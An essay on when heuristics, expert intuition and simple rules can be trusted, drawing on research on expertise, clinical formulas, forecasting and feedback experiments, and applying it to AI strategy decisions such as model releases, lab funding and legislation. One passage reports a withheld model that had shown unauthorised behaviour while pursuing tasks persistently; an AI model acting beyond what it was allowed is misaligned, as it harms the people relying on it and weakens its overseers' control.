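# When Heuristics Can Be Trusted: Feedback, Stable Environments and AI Strategy

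## Two ways a heuristic can earn trust

A heuristic is a way of deciding that uses only part of the available information and processes it simply. For example, a traveller on an unfamiliar street might pick the busiest restaurant without checking the menus, prices or reviews. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) treats how well a heuristic works in an uncertain world as an empirical question that researchers have to answer case by case. It contrasts this with the classical view, which holds that heuristics save effort and therefore lead to more errors than logic or statistics would.

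Research on expert judgement shows that experienced people's intuitions are reliable where the world is regular and feedback is quick and clear. Research on prediction shows that simple rules can beat complex models when data are scarce. Much of the evidence comes from fields such as medicine, firefighting, lending and investment. AI strategy is a much newer field, in which laboratories, governments, funders and individuals try to affect how advanced AI turns out. It is not obvious that either finding applies there.

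### The basic terms

A simple rule is a heuristic put into words or numbers, so that a person or an organisation can follow it and others can check it. "Split the bill equally" is a simple rule. Gigerenzer, in *Why Heuristics Work* (2008), points out that the same rule serves friends who share goods and investors who divide their savings evenly among several funds. In *Heuristics for clueless agents* (2020), Thorstad and Mogensen describe a spectator who has to predict the winner of a tennis match and picks the only player she has heard of. They report that she will do quite well with this one fact, whereas a forecaster who used everything she knew would weigh information about both players and the conditions on the day.

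People can also follow a heuristic without being able to state it. Gigerenzer holds that people can use any of the common heuristics with or without awareness, and that those used without awareness may underlie intuitions.

Skilled intuition is a judgement that comes to mind at once because experience has taught the person to recognise a pattern. For example, most people can hear within a few words on the telephone that a friend is tired. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein use this example in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) to make expert hunches less mysterious. They adopt a definition from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, in which a cue in the situation leads the expert to recall something from memory that provides the answer. A cue is an observable fact from which someone predicts something that nobody can observe yet, such as the flatness in the friend's voice,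 or a dark cloud when someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella.

Kahneman and Klein reserve the word "heuristic" for the shortcuts people use to reach an answer when they have no specific experience to draw on, and they contrast these with skilled intuition. In the wider sense given above, a skilled hunch is also a heuristic, since it is based on a few cues, without a comparison of alternatives.

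The validity of an environment is how stable and strong the relation is between its cues and later outcomes. Kahneman and Klein think it very likely that a burning building gives early signs before it collapses, but unlikely that public information could predict how a particular stock will do, because the price would already reflect it. An environment can have high validity even when luck plays a large part. A strong poker player loses many hands, but her skill at spotting favourable bets still improves with practice.

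Feedback is information about how a judgement or decision turned out. A cook who tastes the soup gets feedback in seconds. Parents who choose a school wait years for it, and they never learn how their child would have done at a different school.

The main alternative to a heuristic is explicit calculation: listing the possible outcomes, giving each a probability and a value, and choosing the option with the highest expected value. An option with possible outcomes 1 to *n*, with probabilities *p* and values *v*, has an expected value of *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ. Suppose a shop offers a £60 warranty on a washing machine, and the machine has a one in ten chance of needing a £300 repair while the warranty runs. Going without the warranty has an expected cost of 0.1 × £300, or £30, so a buyer who calculates turns it down. This result depends on the probability of a repair, which can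 be estimated from repair statistics. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, recount Simon's objection that such methods unrealistically require the decision maker to specify every possible outcome, rank them all and then assign the probabilities.

Ecological rationality is the view that a heuristic is good or bad only relative to the environment in which someone uses it. Gigerenzer illustrates this with organ donation. When he wrote, 28% of Americans were potential donors, compared with 99.9% of the French. He attributes the gap to a heuristic that most people in both countries seem to follow: if there is a default, do nothing about it. Americans must register to become donors, while the French are donors unless they opt out. For someone who would like to donate but never gets round to paperwork, the heuristic therefore gives the right result in France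 but the wrong one in the United States.

### Learning and testing

A fire commander who orders his crew out of a building because something feels wrong and a bank clerk who turns down a loan because the applicant scored too few points are both relying on heuristics. Both heuristics may deserve trust, but for different reasons.

Klein and two colleagues studied fire commanders in the 1980s and found that, under time pressure, the commanders usually thought of only one option. The researchers had expected them to narrow their choice to two and compare them. The commanders imagined carrying out their first idea and went ahead if it seemed to work. If they saw a flaw, they adjusted the plan, and they moved on to another idea only when adjustment failed. The first idea tended to be good because the commanders had more than a decade of experience with fires, both real and mentally rehearsed. That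 practice and its feedback are the reason to trust a commander's hunch, even if he can't explain it. Kahneman and Klein also describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, and who at first could not say how they knew.

The clerk, by contrast, may be new to the job. Her scorecard earns trust because somebody tested it on many past loans in the bank's files, checking how well the scores separated the borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted. Kahneman and Klein think personal lending is a clear case where a formula should replace human judgement, and they report that lenders who made this change now decide more fairly, quickly and cheaply. A scorecard with a handful of questions is a simple rule in the sense above. Lenders also use formulas too complex to count as simple rules,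 but the reason for trusting them is the same.

A heuristic can be *learned*, meaning its user acquired it through practice with feedback, or *tested*, meaning someone has compared it with what happened in many past cases. To judge a learned heuristic, one has to ask how many such cases the person has handled and whether she found out how they ended. Her confidence is a poor substitute for that information. Kahneman and Klein cite a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer that springs to mind for the ball is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. About half the students at Harvard, Princeton and MIT got such a question wrong, and up to 90% did at somewhat less selective universities. The wrong answer comes to mind as quickly as the right move does to a chess master, and nothing about the experience distinguishes them.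 For a tested heuristic, the user's history hardly matters, and one asks instead whether there were enough past cases, whether they resemble the new one, and whether the outcome could be measured.

The two kinds of trust also fail in different situations. A commander who has fought house fires for thirty years has no practice with a skyscraper whose structural supports have lost their heat shielding, a case Kahneman and Klein mention. A scorecard that a bank checked against loans from boom years may be wrong about applicants in a slump, even if the clerk applies it exactly.

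Slow feedback hinders learning from experience much more than it hinders testing a rule. A loan officer who hears of a default three years after approving the loan, with hundreds of other applications in between, will have trouble learning anything from it. The bank can still wait, collect the outcomes and test a rule against them. Poor feedback in a field is therefore a reason to doubt people's intuitions there, but a simple rule might still do well. A rule can't be tested if there are too few comparable past cases, or if the setting changes so much that old cases no longer bear on new ones.

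A heuristic that has earned trust in one way can later earn it in the other. Researchers interviewed the neonatal nurses about particular incidents and listed the cues behind their hunches, so that anyone could check them. Some of these cues had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A second study confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital, and a training programme followed.

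People learn many heuristics from others. Gigerenzer gives the example of medical training, in which instructors teach physicians which cues to look up and in what order. A student who follows such a list in her first month has neither practised nor tested it. She is relying on someone else having done so, and if nobody has, the list is only a custom. This matters for maxims about AI, which can spread widely among thoughtful people even when nobody has had the chance to see them succeed or fail.

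Some reasons to use a heuristic have nothing to do with its track record. Thorstad and Mogensen list three standard ones: people cannot always carry out anything more complicated, a heuristic saves effort, and ignoring information can sometimes make predictions more accurate. Saving effort is a good reason to decide quickly whether to get out of bed, one of their examples, but it is a much weaker reason when the decision is important and there are months to make it.

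### Three decisions about AI

The most familiar of these decisions is whether to release a new model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the version "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont describes the decision as a delay, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI would not release the model. OpenAI released a further version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

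A bar of this sort can serve as a simple rule not to release a model that fails the safety tests. Researchers who commented in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared it to a carmaker's refusal to sell a vehicle whose brakes sometimes fail. But he also said that the information released so far did not show how likely this model was to cause harm, and Fazl Barez of Oxford said that testing cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation. Carmakers have a long record connecting faulty brakes with crashes, but it is much less clear how far any comparable record connects a laboratory's test scores with harm after release. Withholding a model also removes the chance to observe what its release would have done.

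Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, describes a broader, more recent debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to stop releasing future frontier models to the public and keep them for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", so a rule of withholding models whenever in doubt also has risks.

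A second decision is whether a foundation should back a new AI laboratory whose founders promise to be more careful than the existing companies. The foundation could rely on an experienced grant-maker's good feeling about the founders, or follow a rule, such as backing people who have already built something difficult. Or it could calculate, which would mean estimating the chances that the laboratory succeeds, that its example makes competitors safer, and that it merely adds one more competitor to a race. For a donor with a billion dollars to give to any cause, Thorstad and Mogensen recommend gathering substantial evidence and building detailed models of the long-term consequences. They also point out that the usual tools for checking a model require observations of whatever it predicts, and there are none for very long-term effects.

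In the third decision, an advocate must choose whether to support a particular law. In September 2026, US Senate negotiators were working on a draft AI bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI firms, create a power to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. An advocate who follows the rule "support any bill that puts a binding safety duty on developers" will back it. One who follows the rule "oppose any bill that takes away the states' power to act" will fight it. Both rules sound sensible, but that doesn't settle which one to follow. This trade-off recurs in Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House proposal that would have set state laws aside for three years, and that a safety group criticised for doing too little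 about the dangers of advanced AI.

If decisions like these seldom repeat, bring little quick feedback and take place in a changing setting, the good record of heuristics elsewhere may not count for them. In *Smart heuristics for individuals, teams, and organizations*, Gigerenzer, Reb and Luan argue that heuristics enable people to decide under uncertainty, and that most organisations face uncertainty rather than calculable risk. AI companies and foundations seem to be among those organisations. But they also hold that one has to specify the conditions under which a given heuristic performs well. A laboratory's staff can trust a heuristic as the fire commander does only if they have had similar practice, and as the lender does only if somebody holds similar files. A lack of practice and files may also hurt explicit calculation, which needs a source for its probabilities, so it is not enough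 reason to calculate instead.

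## What the records of professions show

Kahneman and Klein had opposite experiences of professional judgement. Klein had watched fire commanders make good decisions under pressure. Kahneman, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, had assessed candidates for officer training with field tests and an interview. He felt that he came to know each candidate and could predict how well they would do in training and later in combat. Figures from the officer school then showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he felt just as sure that he understood each new candidate. He called this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

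### Conditions for skill

Simon held that skilled intuition is recognition. Building on this view, Kahneman and Klein set two necessary conditions for developing it. The environment must be valid enough to provide reliable cues, and the expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Where both conditions hold, Kahneman and Klein expect people with enough talent to develop skill eventually.

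Chess provides both a stable environment and quick feedback. The rules never change, and a player who makes a bad move soon loses a piece. Researchers have estimated that a master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns, and that strong players need about ten years of serious play to learn them. Other skills take far less practice. For example, a child can learn to recognise dogs without seeing thousands of animals.

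Baseball scouts fit the account less well. They see many players and can later look up how each career went. Yet Kahneman and Klein, citing Michael Lewis's book *Moneyball*, report that scouts and managers often missed important facts and gave too much weight to a player's appearance. Their feedback may have been worse than it looks, since a career takes years and a rejected player may never get the chance to prove them wrong. But such an explanation is easy to come up with afterwards. The two conditions would be more informative if someone measured validity and feedback before finding out who was skilled. Kahneman and Klein admit that an environment's validity is not always easy to determine, and they infer that long-term political forecasting has low validity from the experts' failure at it.

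Confidence is a poor guide to skill partly because it often depends on how consistent the available information is, rather than how good it is. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a student who could read fluently at the age of four. Most people asked to guess her university grades immediately think of an average as impressive as her early reading, although early reading predicts grades only weakly. People are especially overconfident when their evidence is both weak and repetitive. A donor who hears three people praise a founder may feel much surer than after hearing one, even if all three are repeating the same story.

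A good record in one task is also a poor guide to performance in another. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill in some of a profession's tasks but not others, and they believe it is found in most professions. Auditors may be good at checking what customers owe a firm but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be able to tell whether a company will do well commercially without being able to tell whether its shares are underpriced. *Domain General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) makes a similar point about musicians, some of whom play well from memory but are weak at sight-reading or improvising.

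Fractionated expertise helps explain the illusion of validity. Finance professionals and intelligence analysts get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, so they have reason to feel competent. Feedback on their long-term judgements is delayed, sparse and ambiguous, so nothing corrects them when they feel just as competent there. Klein found less of this illusion among engineers, weather forecasters and logistics specialists, who typically refuse to give opinions outside their own area. He and Kahneman suggest that people learn where their competence ends from clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. An AI researcher may likewise have learned from hundreds of failed training runs but never practised predicting how a law will change the way rival companies behave.

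### Shanteau's comparison of professions

The psychologist James Shanteau had already compared professions in this way in *Competence in experts* (1992). Decision researchers had found experts' decisions flawed, while cognitive scientists had found experts superior to novices in almost every respect. Shanteau pointed out that the first group had mostly studied people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and the second had mostly studied people in static fields such as physics. He proposed that competence depends on knowledge, personality, cognitive skills and decision strategies, but also on whether the task is suitable, a factor researchers had neglected.

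Kahneman and Klein reproduce Shanteau's two lists of professions. Shanteau found evidence of expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

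Shanteau then looked for differences between the tasks:

| Where experts do well | Where experts do poorly |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge changes |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour |
| Experts agree about what they are looking at | Experts disagree about it |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
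| Much the same task comes up again and again | Each task is different |
| Experts get feedback | Experts get no feedback |
| Experts can analyse the problem objectively | Experts have only subjective ways to analyse it |
| Experts can split the problem into parts | Experts have to judge the problem as a whole |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare |

The table includes Kahneman and Klein's conditions under predictability, repetition and feedback, but it can't show that these are the rows that matter, because the professions differ in many other ways too. A grain inspector, for example, differs from a psychiatrist in most of the rows. She may do better because she gets feedback, because grain doesn't react to her, or because she can measure what she is judging. Telling these explanations apart would require tasks that differ only in feedback, and such tasks are rare among professions.

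Some of the features in the table may also be results of expertise rather than causes of it. Decision aids become common once people have worked out what predicts the outcome, and experts may agree because their field has already found a good method. A young field might therefore look unpromising on this table and still improve.

Later reviews have kept the same explanation. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, hold that people become experts through experience only if the task is predictable and they receive immediate and accurate feedback. Thomas and Lawrence (2018), in *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains*, also use task characteristics to explain why experts in some fields are more skilled than in others. Such reviews compare more professions, but this alone does not separate the effect of feedback from the effects of other conditions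 that tend to accompany it.

### Who counts as an expert

To compare professions, researchers first have to decide who is good at the job. Chess players have ratings based on their wins and losses, but most professions have no comparable measure. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually rely on colleagues' judgments. If firefighters say that a fire would have spread less under a different captain, that captain counts as an expert. Kahneman and Klein think these judgments are enough to distinguish highly competent people from mediocre ones with the same experience.

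Researchers in Kahneman's tradition use a much stricter standard, comparing professionals with the best formula that can be built from the same information. An experienced clinician could easily beat novices but lose to the formula, and so count as a success in one literature and a failure in the other. This difference in standards may partly explain why firefighters look admirable and psychologists look disappointing.

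Colleagues' opinions can also be wrong. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and their co-workers asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. People's ratings of their own expertise correlated at 0.85 with the ratings their peers gave them. The experts agreed closely about who was best, but their rankings were a poor guide to how people did on the questions. A newcomer who asks which people in a field are most respected will get a consistent answer, and may mistake the consistency for evidence of skill.

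Some professions have no outcomes to check judgements against. *Context Matters in Expert Performance* gives the example of a diagnosis with no definitive test. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (2017) describes a fallback that Shanteau helped develop, which checks whether experts treat similar cases alike and different cases differently. This can expose bad judges but can't identify good ones, because an examiner who always gives higher marks for neat handwriting would pass.

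### Formulas against clinicians

The comparisons with formulas avoid this problem because they use outcomes that researchers could measure. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the predictions of clinicians, mostly psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas, on outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had but were more accurate in almost every case.

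In 2000 Grove and four colleagues compared formulas with clinicians' judgment across 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Kahneman and Klein report that formulas did better in 63 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Some of the formulas' largest advantages were in predicting college grades, suicide attempts, job turnover and the length of psychiatric hospital stays. In a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that the later studies had "tended overwhelmingly" to agree with the early ones. That is true in that clinicians rarely did better. But nearly half the studies found no difference, which is a reason to use a formula only if it is cheaper or fairer.

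An experiment by Lewis Goldberg in 1970 helps to explain why people lose. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, in a set of 861 patients whose diagnosis was already known. Each patient had scores on 11 scales. For each clinician, Goldberg estimated how much weight the clinician gave to each scale, which amounts to splitting the judgement *J* into two parts:

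*J* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₁*x*₁₁ + *e*

Here the *x*'s are the patient's scores, the *w*'s are the clinician's usual weights, and *e* is whatever the weights do not explain. Goldberg then dropped *e* and used the weighted sum to judge new patients. These models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The models used no information about patients that the clinicians lacked, so their advantage must come from always reaching the same conclusion about the same case, which people who see a case twice often fail to do.

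Consistency matters most where cues are weak. Suppose a cue points to the right answer 55% of the time. A formula that always follows it will be right 55% of the time, but a person may hardly notice the cue because it fails so often. If she follows it 60% of the time and goes against it otherwise, she will be right in 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 45%, or 51%, of cases, and will lose most of the cue's advantage over guessing. If the cue were right 95% of the time, she would soon learn this from experience and follow it almost always.

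This is why Kahneman and Klein reject the conclusion that clinicians are inept. The studies contain no case of clinicians missing a strong cue that a formula had found. People with enough practice and rapid feedback usually find such cues, except in what Hogarth calls wicked environments, where the feedback misleads them. Kahneman and Klein conclude that formulas have a clear advantage where validity is very low, and also where it is so high that people err only through lapses of attention. Automatic trains at airports are an example of the high-validity case. Where validity is very low, formulas are still often wrong, though less often than people.

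Accuracy is not always the right measure of a diagnosis, however. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) attributes the differences between doctors and rules mainly to their different thresholds for calling a patient ill. A doctor who treats on slight suspicion will miss fewer sick patients but treat more healthy ones, so the better method depends on how bad each mistake is.

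### Political forecasts

Most of these clinical predictions concern individual patients. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied predictions about countries and economies, which are closer to the judgements AI strategy requires. In *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, he describes a series of forecasting tournaments he ran between 1984 and 2003, in which 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists, made about 28,000 predictions.

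As Collins describes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock typically asked experts how likely each of three outcomes was, for example that economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. He scored them on calibration, which is high if events they gave a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. He also scored them on discrimination, which is high if they gave high probabilities to what happened and low ones to what didn't.

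The experts typically had a doctorate and had worked in their field for an average of 12 years. Their forecasts were only slightly more accurate than giving each outcome a one in three chance, and hardly better inside their own field than outside it. Simply predicting that the recent past would continue was usually more accurate, and more sophisticated statistical models were far more accurate. Tetlock also found that the experts who appeared most in the news tended to do worse than the others.

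Kahneman and Klein conclude from this study that long-term political forecasting is impossible. If the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female, they argue, the twentieth century would have gone very differently, but nobody can say how. They also write that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. This seems too harsh, since Collins reports that the experts clearly outperformed a group of Berkeley undergraduates. He also cites the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the questions were hard and the answers on offer were all plausible, which made random guessing look better than it would in ordinary life.

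Tetlock called experts who apply one big idea everywhere hedgehogs, and those who combine many small ones foxes. The foxes scored higher on both measures. When events surprised them, they moved their opinions 59% as far as probability theory required, compared with 19% for the hedgehogs. The rule that the recent past will continue was even simpler than a hedgehog's big idea, and it usually beat the experts, so the hedgehogs' lower scores are not evidence against simple rules in general. The hedgehogs relied on ideas that had not been shown to work in a test.

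More detailed analysis did not reliably help either. In one exercise, Tetlock asked experts how likely Canada was to break up, then had them assign probabilities to many scenarios with different election results, referendums and economic conditions. Their probabilities should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.58, and 2.09 among the foxes. Even after the foxes adjusted their numbers to add up correctly, their forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

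Tetlock's main study covered forecasts of up to five years. A smaller study, *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), tested whether anyone can forecast further ahead, using forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Some were about which countries would openly become nuclear powers. Others, all from 1997, were about which borders would change. The researchers scored each forecast as (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

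On nuclear weapons, the specialists did better than the other forecasters, with an average score of 0.034 against 0.057. They also beat a rule that assumed no change, at both 10 and 25 years, and a rule that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. When forecasters put the chance that a country would go nuclear above 50%, the specialists were wrong 23% of the time and the others 45%. Specialists on borders had no such advantage, averaging 0.097 against 0.092 for everyone else. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, found that the nuclear specialists' lead over the generalists grew as the forecasts reached further ahead.

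These results are hard to reconcile with the view that long-term political forecasting is impossible. Nobody in 1988 could have had much practice at 25-year forecasts of this kind, and the experts answered quickly, at about one country a minute. They may have relied on knowledge about which governments had weapons programmes and how hard it is to build a bomb. If so, people can sometimes forecast well over long periods without feedback on such forecasts, as long as what they know about the causes remains true. Slow feedback alone is therefore not enough reason to dismiss an expert's forecast. This is compatible with Kahneman and Klein's conditions, which concern intuition rather than reasoning from knowledge.

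The evidence is thin, however. Only 15 of the 47 forecasters were nuclear specialists, and only three countries on the list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, changed their status. Tetlock and colleagues chose topics where change is slow to give the forecasters a chance. They acknowledge that the questions may have been easy and the period calm.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear specialists put it at 5% over ten years and 11% over 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists got better scores. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse than the others, at 0.85 against 0.73. As long as a catastrophe does not happen, the forecasters who thought it least likely get the best scores, even if they underestimated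 the danger.

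## What experiments show about delayed and misleading feedback

Comparing grain inspectors with psychiatrists cannot isolate the effect of feedback, because their jobs differ in many other ways. In an experiment, researchers can give everyone the same task and change only one feature, such as how long an action takes to have an effect.

### Actions that take effect late

In the beer distribution game, a teaching exercise from MIT, four players run a supply chain as its retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Every week each player ships beer to the customer below and orders more from the supplier above, and an order takes at least three weeks to arrive. Keeping a case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and an unfilled order for a case costs a dollar. The players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four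 weeks and eight every week after that.

Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, collected the records of 48 games and analysed the 11 that had reliable figures. The 44 players were MIT students and business executives. Their costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used no more information than they had. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because Sterman chose its settings by simulating this same game, but that is unlikely to account for a tenfold gap. In a typical game the players ran short, ordered more and more, and then could not stop the beer already on its way. Customers' purchases rose by four cases a week, while the factories' orders rose by 28, from four to an average peak of 32.

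Sterman found that one formula described most players' orders well:

*O* = *D* + *a*(*T* − *S* − *bL*)

Here *O* is the new order, *D* is the demand the player expects, *T* is her target, *S* is her stock, and *L* is the beer she has ordered but not yet received. The number *a* is the share of the shortfall she tries to make up each week, and *b* is the share of *L* she takes into account. In Sterman's simulations the best value of *b* was 1. The players averaged 0.34, and only five of the 44 had a value above two-thirds.

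Suppose a player is 12 cases short, tries to make up the whole shortfall every week, and receives nothing extra for three weeks. If *b* is 1, she orders 12 extra cases once and then waits. If *b* is 0, she orders 12 extra cases in each of the three weeks, or 36 in all. At the players' average of 0.34, she orders about 25, about twice what she needs. Cooks make a similar mistake when they burn a meal because they forget that an electric hob keeps heating the pan after they turn it off.

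The players went wrong by giving too little weight to one cue, not by relying on a heuristic, since the same formula with better weights kept costs low. Sterman also replaced each player with a formula that used that player's own weights, much as Goldberg had done with his clinicians. The formula was more consistent than the player, but it cut costs by only about 5% because it still used the wrong weights the player had learned.

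Players also drew the wrong lesson from the game. When Sterman asked them afterwards to sketch what customers had bought, most drew a steep rise and then a collapse, although demand had been flat since the fifth week. They blamed the customers for their losses, and many thought that better forecasts of demand would have helped. Croson and Donohue (2006) tested this idea in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* by telling every player the distribution of customer demand and removing the usual business reasons for uneven orders. The swings in orders still grew from one end of the chain to the other, so ignorance of demand cannot be the whole explanation. A player who blames the customers will work on her forecasts, which may not improve her next game.

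Sterman did not run a version of the game without delays, so his results cannot show how much of the trouble the delays caused. Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, varied the delay. Thirteen MIT students, nine of whom finished, set production for a simulated firm in rounds of 30 periods. In most rounds, their production also pushed sales up or down. Diehl varied the strength of this side effect and whether it came at once, after two periods or after four. He scored each round by dividing the lowest achievable cost by the student's actual cost, so a perfect round scored 1. Students averaged 0.70 when there was no side effect and about 0.48 when it was strongest. The length of the delay made almost no difference. Scores averaged 0.55 with no delay, 0.55 with a two-period delay and 0.53 with a four-period delay.

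In 2012 Ozgun and Barlas found nearly the opposite. Their players had to bring an inventory to a target and keep it there. Of the three complications they tested, only delay made scores worse, and longer delays did more harm. They list Diehl and Sterman's *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (1995) among the earlier studies in which delay hurt performance. Diehl's nine students may have been too few to reveal a moderate effect. He also told them how long each delay would be, and he delayed only the side effect on sales, whereas players in the beer game wait for the stock itself. Delay probably does the most harm when it comes between an action and its effect on what the person is trying to control.

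Practice has limited benefits. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, Paich and Sterman had people manage a simulated market repeatedly. Average results improved, but players gained little understanding of how the system worked, and a more complex market hurt experienced players as much as it had hurt beginners. Knowing about the difficulty may not be enough either. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002), Atkins, Wood and Rutgers gave some people their results as graphs and others as tables. People's explanations of their decisions showed that they knew about the complications but could not cope with them well in either format.

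### Seeing only the people one hired

Players of the beer game eventually see the consequences of every order, but an employer never finds out how the applicants she turned down would have done. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) describe their 1978 mathematical model of situations like the employer's. The model combines the quality of someone's judgement with features of the task, and shows how confidence can grow even if the judgement is worthless.

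Suppose 200 people apply for 50 jobs, and 140 of them, or 70%, would do well. The employer believes she can spot talent in an interview, but her choices are no better than drawing names from a hat. On average, the result will be:

| | Would do well | Would do badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Turned down | 105 | 45 | 150 |

She sees only the top row, in which 35 of her 50 choices succeed. Counting the applicants she turned down, she was right about 80 of the 200, or 40%: the 35 successful recruits and 45 of those she rejected. If the firm then trains its recruits well enough that ten of the 15 who would have failed succeed, she sees 45 successes out of 50. That 90% success rate comes from a good pool of applicants and a good training programme, though it looks like excellent judgement.

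In general, before any training, the share of hires who do well is

*b* × *h* / *s*

where *b* is now the share of all applicants who would do well, *h* is the share of those good applicants whom she hires, and *s* is the share of all applicants whom she hires. If she chooses at random, *h* equals *s* and the formula reduces to *b*. Her record then describes the applicants and contains no information about her. It can also make a good judge look bad. If only 10% of applicants would succeed and 30% of an employer's hires do, she has tripled the rate she would get by chance, but she still watches seven in ten of her choices fail.

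Einhorn and Hogarth used a model to show that people could acquire and keep unjustified confidence under a wide range of conditions. The model shows only that this is possible, and how often it happens depends on how real employers treat their evidence. They cite experiments by the psychologist Estes, in which people who followed simulated opinion polls remembered how many times something had happened rather than the proportion of cases in which it happened. An employer with the same habit would remember her many successful recruits and give little thought to how many people she had considered.

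The employer can find out whether she judges applicants well only by hiring some of those she wanted to turn down. Einhorn and Hogarth illustrate the problem with a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip generously and gives those customers better service. Their tips confirm his predictions whether or not he has any skill. He could test himself by serving some of the promising customers badly and some of the others well, but he would lose money if his predictions were right. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people who understand this would always choose to find out whether their judgment is good.

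One-sided feedback also affects tested rules. A bank that checks a scorecard against its past loans has no repayment records for the applicants it refused. The scorecard may work well for applicants like those the bank used to accept and badly for everyone else, and the bank can't tell from its own records. Testing a rule on old records therefore justifies only limited trust in it, however many records there are.

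### Kind and wicked environments

Robin Hogarth later called a learning environment kind if experience in it teaches the right lesson, and wicked if experience teaches a wrong one. Didau (2015), in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, quotes his example of a kind environment, in which a meteorologist knows how weather systems develop, has plenty of current data, and soon finds out whether her forecast was accurate. Hogarth contrasts her with an emergency room physician, who also knows a great deal but often does not hear what became of her patients after they left.

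In 2015 Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer made the idea more exact by separating the setting in which a person learns from the setting in which she uses what she has learned. An environment is kind to the extent that the two match. The employer learns from the people she hired but has to judge everyone who applies, and the two groups may differ. With this definition, one can also look for a mismatch before knowing who performs well, which helps with the worry that people call an environment unsuitable only after its experts have failed.

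Hogarth's most striking example of a wicked environment comes from *The Youngest Science*, a memoir by the physician Lewis Thomas. Daily Kos' *KosAbility On Doctrine and Doctoring* retells the story, which Thomas heard from his father. As an intern, his father watched a respected elderly doctor who seemed able to recognise typhoid before anyone else could see a sign of it. The doctor went from bed to bed feeling patients' tongues and picked out many early cases, and those patients developed typhoid fever within a week or two. He was infecting them himself because he did not wash his hands between patients.

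The story is an anecdote, and nobody can now count how many patients the doctor infected, but it describes a mechanism that the usual advice about feedback would miss. His feedback arrived within two weeks, and a case of typhoid is unambiguous. Years of practice made him more confident and spread the disease further. The rapid, unequivocal feedback that Kahneman and Klein require is therefore not enough when the judgement itself helps to bring about the outcome. Comparing his predictions with the hospital's records would not have exposed the error, because the predictions came true. Exposing it would have required similar patients whom he had diagnosed without touching them.

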